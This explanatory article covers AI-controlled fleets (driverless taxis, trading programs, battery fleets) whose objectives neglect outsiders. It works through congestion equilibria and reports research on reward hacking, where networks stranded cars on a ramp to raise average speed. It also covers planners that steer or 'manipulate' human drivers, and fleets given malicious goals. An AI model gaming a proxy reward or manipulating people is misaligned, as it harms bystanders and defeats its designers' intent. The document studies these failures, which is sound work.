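# AI fleets that optimise at the expense of people outside them: self-driving cars, trading programs and grid assets

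## What is a mixed autonomy system, and who is left out of its objective?

In a mixed autonomy system, software controls some of the participants and the others decide for themselves. The most visible example is city streets with driverless taxis. Other examples are stock markets where programs trade alongside people, and power grids where a company operates thousands of connected batteries together. In each case, the operator chooses the software's objective, which may leave out people the operator neither controls nor serves.

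Westchester, a residential district of Los Angeles near the city's airport, had a mild version of this problem in the spring of 2026, when driverless taxis from the American company Waymo began parking on its streets between trips. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026), one resident, Chuck Hudson, estimated that they stopped outside his house between six and twelve times a day, sometimes at one or two in the morning, with headlights shining through the windows and reversing alarms audible in the bedroom. Another resident complained that they took up scarce parking space. A third did not mind them, since they were usually "in and out". Waymo said that parking between trips reduces congestion, saves energy and gets cars to riders faster, and that waiting on the street cuts the distance they drive empty. Traci Park,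 the local city councilmember, said that the practice broke city law and that Waymo had agreed to stop it in Westchester.

Waymo's reasons are decent. Riders wait less, the company saves electricity, and other motorists meet fewer empty cars, but none of these reasons takes Hudson's sleep into account. Keeping the cars moving would not end the trouble either. Bernabe (2026), in *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac*, reported that empty Waymo cars circled the residential streets of a neighbourhood in northwest Atlanta, about 50 of them between six and seven one morning by a resident's estimate. Whether parked or moving, an empty taxi takes up room that somebody else could use.

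### Fleets, outsiders and objectives

The term "mixed autonomy" comes from traffic research. In *Flow*, a software framework for simulating traffic, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) defined it as everything between no automation of a given type and full automation of that type. A city that automates half its traffic lights and leaves the rest on fixed timers therefore has mixed autonomy. Wu and colleagues add that the definition requires a boundary, such as a stretch of road or a whole urban region. A fleet's share, the fraction of all participants that belong to it, depends on where the analyst draws that boundary. For example, a taxi company could run one car in a hundred across a city and one in five outside the airport.

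A fleet is the set of participants that act under one objective, whether one computer controls them all or each runs its own copy of the software. Outsiders are participants that the fleet's operator does not control. A rival company's taxi is an outsider, and so is Hudson, who uses the same curb.

The objective is the quantity that the software is designed to maximise or minimise. For a taxi fleet, it might be the riders' total waiting time plus the cost of electricity; for a trading program, it might be profit after fees. Anything left out of the objective affects the software's decisions only if it changes something that is included. If blocking driveways leads to fines, and the objective counts fines as a cost, the fleet will start to avoid blocking them.

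Software of this sort often learns its behaviour by reinforcement learning. The program starts without full knowledge of how its surroundings respond, as Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Be Considerate*, so it has to learn by trying out actions, in a simulator or in the world. After each action it gets a number called a reward, and it gradually shifts towards the behaviour that brings the most reward over time. The rule that assigns the reward is the program's objective.

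Wu and colleagues favoured this method for traffic because human drivers, limited sensors and many interacting vehicles are too complex for any single mathematical model. It also lets the designer choose almost any objective. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a suitable distance from the one ahead, serves the comfort and pacing of one vehicle, but they wanted controllers that would raise the average speed of all vehicles on the road. Successors to *Flow* share this outlook. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections* (2021) used simulated junctions in which drivers outside the fleet followed a standard model of human driving, and it measured success by how quickly traffic as a whole got through.

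An academic simulating a junction has every reason to count all the cars, but a company that sells rides answers to its riders and owners. A fleet is self-interested if its objective counts only what its own members gain and lose, and considerate, or "altruistic" as some researchers prefer, if its objective also gives some weight to outsiders. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) models an extreme case in which automated cars try to minimise the total travel time of everybody on the network, while human drivers each minimise their own.

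### Externalities, and losses that pass through prices

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts. In their graduate textbook *Transportation Network Analysis*, Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) stress that the people affected had no say in the decision. Their examples include factory pollution, which fouls the air for neighbours, and education, which lowers crime and so benefits people who never went to class.

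AI safety researchers more often speak of side effects, meaning changes that a program causes on the way to its goal. Unlike negative externalities, side effects can be welcome. For example, residents may like it when a fleet happens to light up a dark street. Side effects are a problem only when they leave somebody worse off. Dario Amodei and colleagues, in a 2016 passage that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues quote, treated avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

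Even then, people can be worse off in ways that call for different responses. Some harms are real externalities, which shrink the total available to everyone. A driver stuck behind a stationary taxi loses minutes that nobody else gains, a pedestrian is put at risk when a car passes too closely, and a generator burns fuel when it starts up to cover an avoidable peak.

Other losses reach people only through prices or competition for customers, and Waymo also provides examples of these. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data firm Gridwise showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) describes a similar complaint from a drivers' union in Atlanta about lower pay, fewer fares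 and longer waits between them. The union had no systematic data and relied on drivers' reports and screenshots of their earnings. Neither account establishes that Waymo caused the fall in earnings.

If the fare for a trip drops from $20 to $17, the price change itself only moves $3 from the driver to the passenger. If a passenger picks a driverless car over a human driver, the passenger gets the ride they preferred, and the driver loses a fare but has that time free for other work, if there is any. Economists call these effects pecuniary externalities and mostly don't consider them a fault in the market. Every new business that succeeds takes customers from an old one, so a rule against operators causing such losses would forbid competition.

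That argument is about totals, and the driver still has rent to pay. A city may well decide that people who lose their living to a new technology deserve help, and that would be consistent with the economics. But it would be helping them out of fairness, whereas it would act on a blocked lane because the blockage wastes everybody's time.

The argument also presupposes fair competition. A trading program can post large orders that it is designed to cancel, so that other traders misread demand and pay too much. The owner of many batteries can hold back power during a shortage to push the price up. In both cases the victims lose money through prices, but the operator gains from a false signal or from scarcity it created. Holding back power also does real damage, because a more expensive plant has to run in place of the idle battery. A loss that comes through prices can therefore still be wrongful,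 depending on how the price moved.

### Two roads and 1,000 drivers

Congestion is the easiest real externality to put into numbers. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel each morning from the same suburb to the same city centre and can choose between two roads. Road A takes every driver on it 5 minutes, plus one minute for every 50 cars on the road. Road B takes 15 minutes, plus one minute for every 100 cars.

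If all 1,000 drivers took A, the trip would last 25 minutes, while B stood empty at 15. Some of them would switch, and switching would go on for as long as one road was faster than the other. It stops when the two times are equal:

5 + x/50 = 15 + (1,000 − x)/100

Collecting the terms gives 3x/100 = 20, so about 667 cars use A and 333 use B, and every trip takes 18.33 minutes. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Yi and Wei, like most of the field, use the traffic version, called the Wardrop equilibrium, in which every route in use takes the same time and no unused route is quicker.

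Real drivers are less exact than this. Boyles and colleagues describe a looser rule under which drivers tolerate a slower road if the difference is below some threshold. If these 1,000 drivers ignored differences of up to two minutes, any split with 600 to 733 cars on A would last. The strict equilibrium lies inside that range and is much easier to work with.

Now suppose that a planner could assign each driver to a road and wanted the smallest total travel time. With x cars on A, the minutes of all drivers together come to

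x(5 + x/50) + (1,000 − x)(15 + (1,000 − x)/100) = 25,000 − 30x + 0.03x²

which is lowest at x = 500. Half the drivers take A and need 15 minutes; the other half take B and need 20. The mean is 17.5 minutes. This is the system optimum, the arrangement with the lowest total cost over all participants. It saves 833 driver-minutes every morning compared with the equilibrium, about 4.5 per cent.

Compared with the equilibrium, the optimum saves drivers on A 3.33 minutes but adds 1.67 minutes for drivers on B. It would not last by itself, because anyone on B could save five minutes by moving to A.

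A saving of this size is ordinary. Boyles and colleagues report that in models of whole cities, including Istanbul and Chicago, the gap between equilibrium and optimum is typically a few per cent of total travel time. That still amounts to a great many hours across a city, and the flows on particular streets can differ by more. If travel time rises linearly with traffic, as on roads A and B, total travel time at equilibrium is at most a third above the optimum on any network. There is no such limit if travel time rises towards infinity as a road fills.

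### The marginal cost to others

The economists Arthur Pigou, in 1920, and Frank Knight, in 1924, recognised that drivers who each choose the best route for themselves may not make the best overall use of the roads. An extra car on a busy road slows the others, and a self-interested driver ignores that delay.

Write t(x) for the travel time on a road with x cars. All of them together spend x · t(x) minutes. When one more car joins, the total rises by

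t(x + 1) + x · [t(x + 1) − t(x)]

The first term is the newcomer's own travel time. The second is the added delay, t(x + 1) − t(x), multiplied by the x drivers already on the road. When travel time rises in a straight line, the added delay per car is the slope of that line; for a curve, the slope is a close approximation. The marginal cost to others, meaning the extra burden that one more unit of use places on everyone else, is therefore x times the slope of the travel-time function. This is x/50 minutes on road A and x/100 minutes on road B.

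| | Equilibrium: road A | Equilibrium: road B | Optimum: road A | Optimum: road B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 667 | 333 | 500 | 500 |
| Driver's own time (minutes) | 18.33 | 18.33 | 15 | 20 |
| Marginal cost to others (minutes) | 13.33 | 3.33 | 10 | 5 |
| Sum (minutes) | 31.67 | 21.67 | 25 | 25 |

Drivers compare their own travel times on the two roads, and at the equilibrium these are equal, so nobody switches. But a driver who takes A adds ten minutes more to everyone else's combined travel time than the same driver would on B, and has no reason to notice. At the optimum, a driver's own time plus the delay to others is the same on both roads, so no driver could reduce total travel time by switching.

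Halfway through the process, 600 cars are on A and 400 are on B. The trip takes 17 minutes on A and 19 on B, so one driver switches from B to A and saves about two minutes. This delays each of the 600 drivers already on A by 1.2 seconds, or 12 minutes in total. The 399 who remain on B save about four minutes in total. The driver who switched therefore gains about two minutes, while the other 999 lose about eight in total. None of the drivers on A would notice an extra 1.2 seconds among the waits at traffic lights.

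This is why appeals to good manners do little here, and why economists have long proposed tolls equal to the marginal cost to others. Unlike a lone driver, a fleet with many cars on road A bears the part of the 12 minutes that falls on its own cars. If the fleet is self-interested, it ignores the rest.

### The same structure in markets and on power grids

The users of roads, financial markets and power grids share a limited resource, and how well each user fares depends on what the others do. In a stock market, a limited number of shares are on offer near the current price, so a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers and the next buyer pays more. A power grid has limited capacity in its generators, cables and transformers. If a thousand batteries charge in the same cheap hour, voltage may sag for the houses nearby, or the utility may have to install a bigger transformer and spread the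 cost over everyone's bills. An operator of many cars, trading accounts or batteries can consider only the effects on its own fleet.

The likeness is limited because a minute lost in traffic is gone, while the extra money a buyer pays for a share goes to the seller. Most of the harm to outsiders on roads is therefore real in the sense above. In financial markets, much of it passes through prices. Power grids have both kinds of harm, since the same charging decision can raise the price of electricity and overload a transformer.

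## How does an objective come to neglect people outside the fleet?

A fleet can neglect outsiders without anybody wishing them harm. Its reward may leave them out, use a poor proxy for what they care about, or count them only on some roads or at some hours. The software may also predict how people will react and use the prediction to influence what they do.

### Outsiders missing from the reward

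Suppose a car's reward falls with every second of its own trip and includes a large penalty for collisions. The penalty protects other road users only from being hit, though the designer might think it protects them fully. The car can delay them by any amount without lowering its score, so a manoeuvre that saves its passenger half a second and delays ten other drivers by five seconds each would raise the score.

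*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) simulated this kind of driving. An automated car was moving into the lane of a human driver, who wanted only to keep a steady speed. With a selfish reward, the car squeezed into a small gap and the driver had to brake. More courteous versions left a larger gap, and the most courteous left enough room for the driver to keep the same speed. At an intersection, the selfish car turned left at once and made the driver brake, while the courteous car waited for the driver to pass. A collision penalty does not rule out these selfish manoeuvres if the driver brakes in time.

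Designers can easily write a reward like this by default. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) used one as its "selfish" baseline. Apart from avoiding collisions, the reward depended only on the automated car's own state. A taxi company already records its riders' waiting times, but it would have to make a separate effort to measure the delay to a driver three cars back.

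### Average speed in place of commute time

A designer who does want to count everybody needs a number that the software can calculate, and the obvious number may be the wrong one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) give the standard demonstration in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used *Flow*, Wu and colleagues' traffic framework, to simulate a highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars followed a common formula for human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get close to the car in front. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning set the acceleration of the automated cars. Its only inputs were the positions and speeds of those cars and of the cars immediately ahead of and behind them.

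The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded the network for high average speed, which sounds like much the same thing. Smaller networks learned to merge cars onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there a little. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp and kept them there. The average speed rose because highway drivers no longer had to brake for merging cars, but the average commute got much longer because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

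Both can happen at once, as in this invented example. Twenty cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with a kilometre to go. If the ramp car merges, it averages 15 metres per second and slows the others from 20 to 18. If it stops, the others stay at 20.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars (m/s) | 18 | 20 |
| Speed of the ramp car (m/s) | 15 | 0 |
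| Average speed (m/s) | 17.9 | 19.0 |
| Trip time of each highway car (seconds) | 56 | 50 |
| Trip time of the ramp car (seconds) | 67 | no limit |

By stopping, the ramp car saves the highway drivers a total of 111 seconds. Its own trip would have taken 67 seconds, so after 178 seconds on the ramp, total travel time is worse than if it had merged, and it keeps getting worse for as long as the car stays there. On a real highway, new drivers would keep arriving and saving a few seconds each, but other cars would also pile up on the ramp.

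The average speed does not reflect any of this because a car's speed cannot fall below zero. One car can lower the sum of speeds by at most its own 15 metres per second, whether it waits for a minute or a day, while the 20 highway cars together add 40. Travel time is distance divided by speed, so it can grow without limit.

The people who gained were mostly human drivers on the highway, and the losers included people riding in the fleet's cars, so the fleet wasn't favouring its own passengers. The average gave everyone on the ramp the same weight as everyone else, but the network's behaviour still left them worse off. The same reward would harm people outside the fleet just as readily if they were a small group whose absence let a larger group travel faster.

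The networks were tiny, even for 2022. The one that Pan and colleagues used as their example of acceptable driving in this task had four hidden units, the basic elements of a neural network. They trained others of various sizes to maximise average speed. Of the 23 they could clearly classify, one of the researchers labelled seven problematic. In their traffic tests, letting the network choose its accelerations in finer steps left its score on the flawed reward about the same but lowered its score on the true objective.

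### Counting only some roads or some hours

Pan and colleagues sorted faulty rewards into three types. A *misweighted* reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little. An *ontological* error uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as speed instead of commute time. An error of *scope* measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a period. Their example is a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

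Suppose that a planner can assign all 1,000 drivers on the two roads from the previous section but has sensors only on road A. Sending 100 drivers down A and 900 down B cuts the trip on A from 18.33 minutes to 7, and the sensors record only this improvement. The trip on B now takes 24 minutes, and the average over all drivers has risen from 18.33 to 22.3. An objective can also leave out certain hours. If a taxi company counted disturbance to residents only during the day, its software would apply no penalty for using Chuck Hudson's street at one in the morning.

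Pan and colleagues tested four faulty rewards in traffic. The true objective in each case was short commutes without much acceleration.

| Fault in the reward | Type | Effect on the true objective |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No decline |
| Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Decline |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Decline |
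| Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Decline |

A faulty reward does not always do damage, but three of these four did. In each of those three cases, performance on the true objective dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. An operator who tested a small network and then deployed a larger one would have had little warning that the policy had gone wrong. The last reward failed because a car that waits outside the monitored stretch does not lower the reading.

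### The same ramp in later work

A competent engineer might choose average speed because it works well as long as people drive normally, as Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explained in *Correlated Proxies*. They ran the merging simulation with automated cars that imitated human driving, and found that higher average speeds did go with shorter commutes. This relationship no longer held once they trained a network to maximise speed, because doing so led the network into situations that normal driving hardly ever produces. Human drivers do not stop on a ramp indefinitely, so nobody watching them would learn that the measure rewards it.

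Pan and colleagues had found the opposite in this simulation, with speed negatively correlated with their true objective. The results are compatible because Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over the driving of their own networks. How well a measure stands in for an objective depends on whose behaviour generated the data.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a definition. A stand-in is a measure that correlates with the true objective under some ordinary "base" behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the stand-in produces behaviour that scores lower on the true objective than the base behaviour did. They therefore propose rewarding the stand-in but subtracting a penalty for straying from the base behaviour.

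score = stand-in reward − λ × distance from base behaviour

The distance compares how often each situation and action comes up under the new behaviour and under the base behaviour. The favoured version grows steeply when the new behaviour leads to situations that the base behaviour almost never produces. In theory, the penalty's weight, λ, should be proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the stand-in and the true objective, so a better stand-in needs a lighter penalty.

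Each network's score measured commute time, and scores closer to zero were better. A network that imitated human drivers scored −2,280. A network trained on average speed alone scored −57,380, about 25 times worse, because its stopped car blocked the cars behind it on the ramp. With the best penalty, the score was −1,150, close to the −930 of a network trained on commute time itself.

That is an impressive recovery, but it depends on choosing λ well. At a quarter of the best value, the score fell back to −54,350. The method also anchors the system to ordinary behaviour, so if human drivers already treat some people badly, a fleet that stays close to human driving will probably do the same.

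In September 2026, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) used the ramp to test a method for designing rewards without running any cars, even simulated ones. Two language models discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. A person or another language model then compares pairs of imagined outcomes described by those features, and a program finds the weights that fit the answers. To test a reward, the researchers checked whether it ranked 500 simulated drives in the same order as a reward they had designated as correct. They scored the match between the two rankings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no relation.

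The traffic experiments used two "correct" rewards. One was the average speed of all vehicles, and the other combined speed, safe distances and gentle acceleration. A language model made the comparisons, using either a brief that a careful person might write or a more detailed one based on the correct reward's code.

| | Average speed | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| New method, ordinary brief | 0.95 | −0.03 |
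| New method, detailed brief | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Language model writes the reward directly, ordinary brief | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Language model writes the reward directly, detailed brief | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Average speed is easy to specify, and no method recovered the mixed reward well from a written brief. However, optimising average speed stranded cars on the ramp in 2022. A score of 0.95 shows that the method reproduced the objective in the brief, but not whether that objective was the right one to set.

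The briefs show how easy the mistake is to make. A language model wrote the detailed one, which described average speed as a reward that "maintains high speeds for every driver on the road", but the reward failed to do this in Pan and colleagues' work. Under the ordinary brief, the fleet was to avoid situations where cars are stuck, though an automated car might wait a moment on the ramp to prevent a jam. Average speed cannot enforce that limit on waiting, because a car that has waited an hour lowers the current average no more than one that has just stopped. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train cars on the rewards they produced, so their results don't show how such cars would behave.

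The mixed reward would have favoured letting the ramp car merge, at least in the small example above. Its speed term takes each car's shortfall from a target speed, squares the shortfalls, adds them up and takes the square root. With a target of 20 metres per second, stopping the ramp car produces a shortfall of 20, while merging produces √(20 × 2² + 5²), about 10, so merging scores better. Squaring gives extra weight to very slow cars, but with 100 cars on the highway instead of 20, stopping the ramp car would again score better.

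### Drivers as something to steer

The cars on the ramp affected other drivers without modelling how those drivers would respond. A planner that models those responses can influence other drivers much more. Engineers traditionally designed automated cars to predict where other cars would go and keep out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that other drivers react to an automated car whether or not its software accounts for it, and proposed planning with those reactions in mind.

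The mathematics is a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The automated car moves first, and the human driver sees its move and responds. In the notation of Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, x is the current situation, u_A is what the automated car does and u_H is what the human does. R_A and R_H are their rewards. The driver's predicted response to a plan u_A is

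u_H\*(x, u_A) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_A, u_H)

and the car chooses

u_A\* = the u_A that maximises R_A(x, u_A, u_H\*(x, u_A))

For each plan it considers, the car predicts how the driver would respond, scores the outcome by its own reward and keeps the plan with the highest score. It repeats the calculation as the situation changes. The researchers usually learn R_H from recordings of people driving, by looking for the reward that best explains what they did.

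The driver's wishes appear only in the first line, where they help predict the driver's reaction. Unless the designer also writes them into R_A, the car gives no weight to a driver's dislike of braking when it picks a plan, even if it has modelled that dislike exactly. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues contrasts two cars changing lanes. One treats the human as a moving obstacle, so it cautiously merges behind, while the other predicts that the human will brake, so it merges in front.

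Whether this harms the driver depends on R_A. For example, a driver on a ramp may want to join a highway ahead of an automated car. The car has two plans, and the model predicts the driver's response to each.

| Car's plan | Driver's predicted response | Car's delay | Driver's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up and close the gap | Brakes and waits | 0 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Ease off and open the gap | Merges in front | 2 seconds | 0 seconds |

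The car closes the gap if R_A counts only its own delay, but opens it if R_A counts both delays equally, because a two-second delay is better than a six-second one. The equations and the model of the driver are the same in both cases.

The planner that Sadigh and colleagues built merged in front of people to slow them down, and blocked two lanes to move them into a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so that the human would go first. The designers didn't program these manoeuvres by hand, but they did reward some of their effects. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* reports that they put the negative square of the human's speed into the car's reward, so the car scored higher the slower the human went. The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reported user studies that supported the model.

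In a simulation in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023), one optimisation produced both kinds of behaviour. In the first scenario, an automated car braked in front of a fast driver to make them change lanes. The driver ended up going 20 per cent faster, but the cars already on the road had to speed up and slow down more than they otherwise would. In the second scenario, a lane was about to end and the gaps in the next lane were too small for the human driver to merge. The automated car moved over and slowed down to let the driver in.

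To open a gap of the right size, the car had to estimate how much room the driver wanted. Wang and colleagues had it alternate five seconds of watching with five seconds of "probing", in which it chose the actions that would reveal the most about the driver. The probing car estimated that the driver wanted about 48 metres, close to the real-world average of 42 at that speed. A car that only watched estimated 109. The better estimate also meant that the cars behind had to adjust their speed 38 per cent less than they did for the car that only watched.

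The best argument for planners that predict how people will react to a car is that a considerate car needs those predictions as much as a selfish one does, and that a car influences people even if its planner ignores this. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh makes a similar case and complains that the industry tends to treat people as disturbances, like moving obstacles. I see little wrong with the prediction itself; the problem is what the car is rewarded for doing with it.

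A fleet's objective can leave out the effects on the people it steers, even when its purpose is good. *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Chari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to smooth traffic and curb aggressive driving, for example by getting a tailgater to back off. It adapts a method for robot dogs that herd sheep. The designer states the desired behaviour as a condition, such as keeping a driver's speed below some maximum, and the software computes how the automated cars can bring it about. In the main simulations, it selected the solution that required the least acceleration and braking from the automated cars, without counting the human driver's braking.

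Lazar and colleagues had a public aim too, which was to fit more cars on the road. Automated cars can follow one another closely, so their planner nudged human drivers out of the way until the automated cars could travel in a row. They acknowledged that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human. They also derived a formula for the maximum benefit. If cars are 5 metres long, human drivers leave gaps of 30 metres and automated cars leave gaps of 10 metres between themselves, the best arrangement fits at most about 21 per cent more cars than the worst allocation of cars to lanes.

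To keep the calculation manageable, each automated car in their scheme modelled its influence on one human driver and treated everyone else's actions as fixed. If that driver brakes and the next one back has to brake too, the plan omits the second driver's reaction, even when the reward is meant to serve the whole road.

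## When does a fleet's gain come at other people's cost?

A fleet that ignores outsiders can still benefit them. *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* (Wan, 2012) proved that, under certain conditions, a self-interested fleet shortens everyone's trip and people outside it gain the most. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a similar route choice and found that small self-interested fleets saved time while human drivers lost it. The two results are compatible, and the studies differ mainly in how fully the human drivers respond to what the fleet does.

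### A fleet that helps everyone

In Wan's model, all travellers go from the same starting point to the same destination by one of several parallel roads. The travel time on a road depends only on how many vehicles use it, and always rises with traffic, at a steady or increasing rate. Some travellers belong to a fleet, whose coordinator assigns them to roads to minimise the fleet's total travel time. The others each take whichever road is fastest.

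The outsiders' choices follow the Wardrop equilibrium, but the fleet follows a different rule. If a road carries x cars, of which f belong to the fleet, then the sum

travel time + f × slope of the travel-time function

must be the same on every road the fleet uses, and at least as high on the roads it avoids. The second term is the part of the marginal cost to others that falls on the fleet's own cars. A fleet that contained every car would count the whole of that cost and reach the system optimum.

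Suppose a fleet of 700 cars shares roads A and B with 300 outsiders, who all use A, the faster road. The fleet puts 300 cars on A and 400 on B, so A carries 600 cars and takes 17 minutes, while B takes 19. Moving one fleet car from B to A would save its passenger about two minutes and the rest of the fleet on B about four minutes in total, but it would add about six minutes in total for the fleet's cars on A. The fleet would gain nothing overall, so it leaves the car on B.

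| Fleet size | Fleet cars on A | Fleet cars on B | Outsiders' trip (minutes) | Fleet's mean trip | Mean of all trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 18.33 | 18.33 | 18.33 |
| 500 | 167 | 333 | 18.33 | 18.33 | 18.33 |
| 700 | 300 | 400 | 17.00 | 18.14 | 17.80 |
| 900 | 433 | 467 | 15.67 | 17.74 | 17.53 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | none left | 17.50 | 17.50 |

Wan proved in general that whenever a fleet changes the number of cars on any road, its own average trip and the outsiders' trip both become shorter than they were without a fleet. If there is only one fleet, both trips keep getting shorter as it grows.

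The theorem's claim that outsiders gain has a short proof. Before the fleet formed, every road in use took the same time, 18.33 minutes in the example. The total number of cars has not changed, so if some road now carries more of them, another carries fewer and takes less than 18.33 minutes. Outsiders can take that road, so their trip must be shorter than before. This holds even for a fleet designed to slow outsiders down, provided that every outsider switches to the fastest road. The proof that the fleet also gains is longer and uses the assumption that delays rise at a steady or increasing rate.

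The fleet uses the slower road, which leaves outsiders more space on the faster one. With a fleet of 700, an outsider saves 1.33 minutes and a fleet member saves 0.19 minutes on average. Any member would therefore do better to leave and drive alone, although Wan also showed that outsiders' trips never get shorter when members leave. Battifarano and Qian (2023), in *The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks*, suggest why people might stay anyway. A taxi passenger can do something else during the ride, and a regular user of a navigation app may accept a poor route on one trip if the app saves time on average.

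### Fleets too small to matter

The first two rows of the table are identical apart from the fleet. A fleet of 300 sends 100 cars to A and 200 to B, and the outsiders fill the remaining places until both roads take 18.33 minutes again. If the fleet moved another car off A, an outsider would take its place.

This stops working once the fleet has taken over road B completely, because no outsiders are left on B to move. In the example, that happens at 500 cars. Wan gives a formula for the threshold when every road is in use at the original equilibrium. It starts with the total delay that one more car on each road would cause the others there. The threshold is the smallest of these delays multiplied by the sum of 1/slope over all the roads. For A and B, the smallest delay is 3.33 minutes, so the threshold is 3.33 × (50 + 100) = 500. If some roads were empty at the start, a smaller fleet might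 begin to use one of them.

Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024), in *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, extended the idea beyond parallel roads to networks with one origin and one destination. Under mild conditions on the delays, if a fleet with a given share of traffic uses only routes that outsiders also use, then any smaller fleet leaves the traffic on each road the same as it would be without coordination. In their example with three parallel roads, the fleet had no effect until its share reached about 25 per cent. They also proved that on parallel roads a larger fleet share never makes traffic less efficient.

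If outsiders behaved as these models require, a taxi company with a few per cent of the cars would therefore not affect anyone's travel time by its choice of roads. A navigation app might have more influence. Toso and colleagues, like Battifarano and Qian, count such apps as possible fleets because they can direct many drivers towards a shared goal.

### Human drivers who lose

Jamróz and colleagues also used 1,000 drivers and two routes, which they describe as alternative ways across a river. Route A takes 5 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 500 cars. Route B takes 15 minutes and has a capacity of 800. The travel time is

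time when empty × (1 + (cars ÷ capacity)²)

so a route that is exactly full takes twice as long as an empty one.

Their human drivers are less perfect than Wan's. Each driver keeps an estimate of the travel time on each of the two routes. After a trip, the driver updates the estimate for the route they took, giving 20 per cent weight to that day's travel time and 80 per cent to the old estimate. The estimate for the other route stays the same, even if it is out of date. Drivers also have fixed personal tastes, which can lead them to prefer a slower route, and they choose at random on one day in ten.

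The fleet's cars drive like everybody else's. Their advantage is that each day the operator correctly predicts how many people will take each route, then assigns its own cars. The simulation ran with only human drivers for 200 days, then a fleet replaced some of them. The researchers compared travel times on days 301 to 400 with those on days 101 to 200.

The fleet had five possible goals. Each was to minimise a different weighted sum of the fleet's total travel time and the human drivers' total travel time.

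| Goal | Weight on fleet's time | Weight on humans' time | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | Fleet gains, humans lose | Both gain, humans more |
| Social | 1 | 1 | Fleet loses, humans gain | Both gain if the fleet is very large |
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | Fleet loses, humans gain | Fleet loses heavily, humans gain |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 | Much like selfish | Traffic swings between routes; all can lose |
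| Disruptive | 1 | −9 | Much like selfish | Much like malicious |

A small selfish fleet sent every car to A. This shortened its own trips, lengthened those of the remaining human drivers and made traffic as a whole less efficient. Above a fleet share of around 25 per cent, crowding A would mostly have delayed the fleet's own cars, so it sent some of them to B. Both groups then did better than before, and the human drivers gained more, much as in Wan's theorem. This threshold is unrelated to the 25 per cent in Toso and colleagues' example, where smaller fleets had no effect on anyone.

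The malicious goal has a plausible motive. Jamróz and colleagues suggest that an operator might want to drive other vehicles out of an area in order to control it later. The disruptive goal is the same, but with a limit on what the fleet will sacrifice to achieve it. For a small fleet, the results looked much like those of ordinary self-interest, so a city that saw only the travel times would have trouble telling an aggressive operator from an indifferent one.

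The researchers also varied how much the human drivers' tastes differed. When tastes varied widely and many people took a slower route, the fleet gained more and the humans tended to lose slightly. When people reliably chose the route they expected to be faster, a selfish fleet improved travel times for both groups, especially if it was large, and the humans gained the most.

The results also depended on congestion. The standard 1,000 cars were 77 per cent of the two routes' combined capacity, according to an earlier version of the work, *Social impact of CAVs* (2024). In lighter traffic, the fleet gained considerably at the human drivers' expense, and the harm increased with the fleet's share. The turning point near 25 per cent therefore applies to moderate traffic and is not a general safety limit. In very heavy traffic, the fleet had little to gain because neither route offered it much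 of an advantage. The results for intermediate congestion are less clear, because the fleet did better than the humans according to the article's text but worse according to a figure caption.

In a further experiment, drivers could join or leave the fleet. Jamróz and colleagues modelled the comforts of a driverless car, such as not having to drive, by multiplying its perceived travel time by a discount factor. Without these comforts, a selfish fleet typically settled at a share of about 20 per cent, at which the fleet gained and human drivers lost. Greater comforts produced larger fleets, and human drivers could then gain. Fleets with malicious or disruptive goals grew largest overall, which gives an operator who wants market share a reason to adopt those goals.

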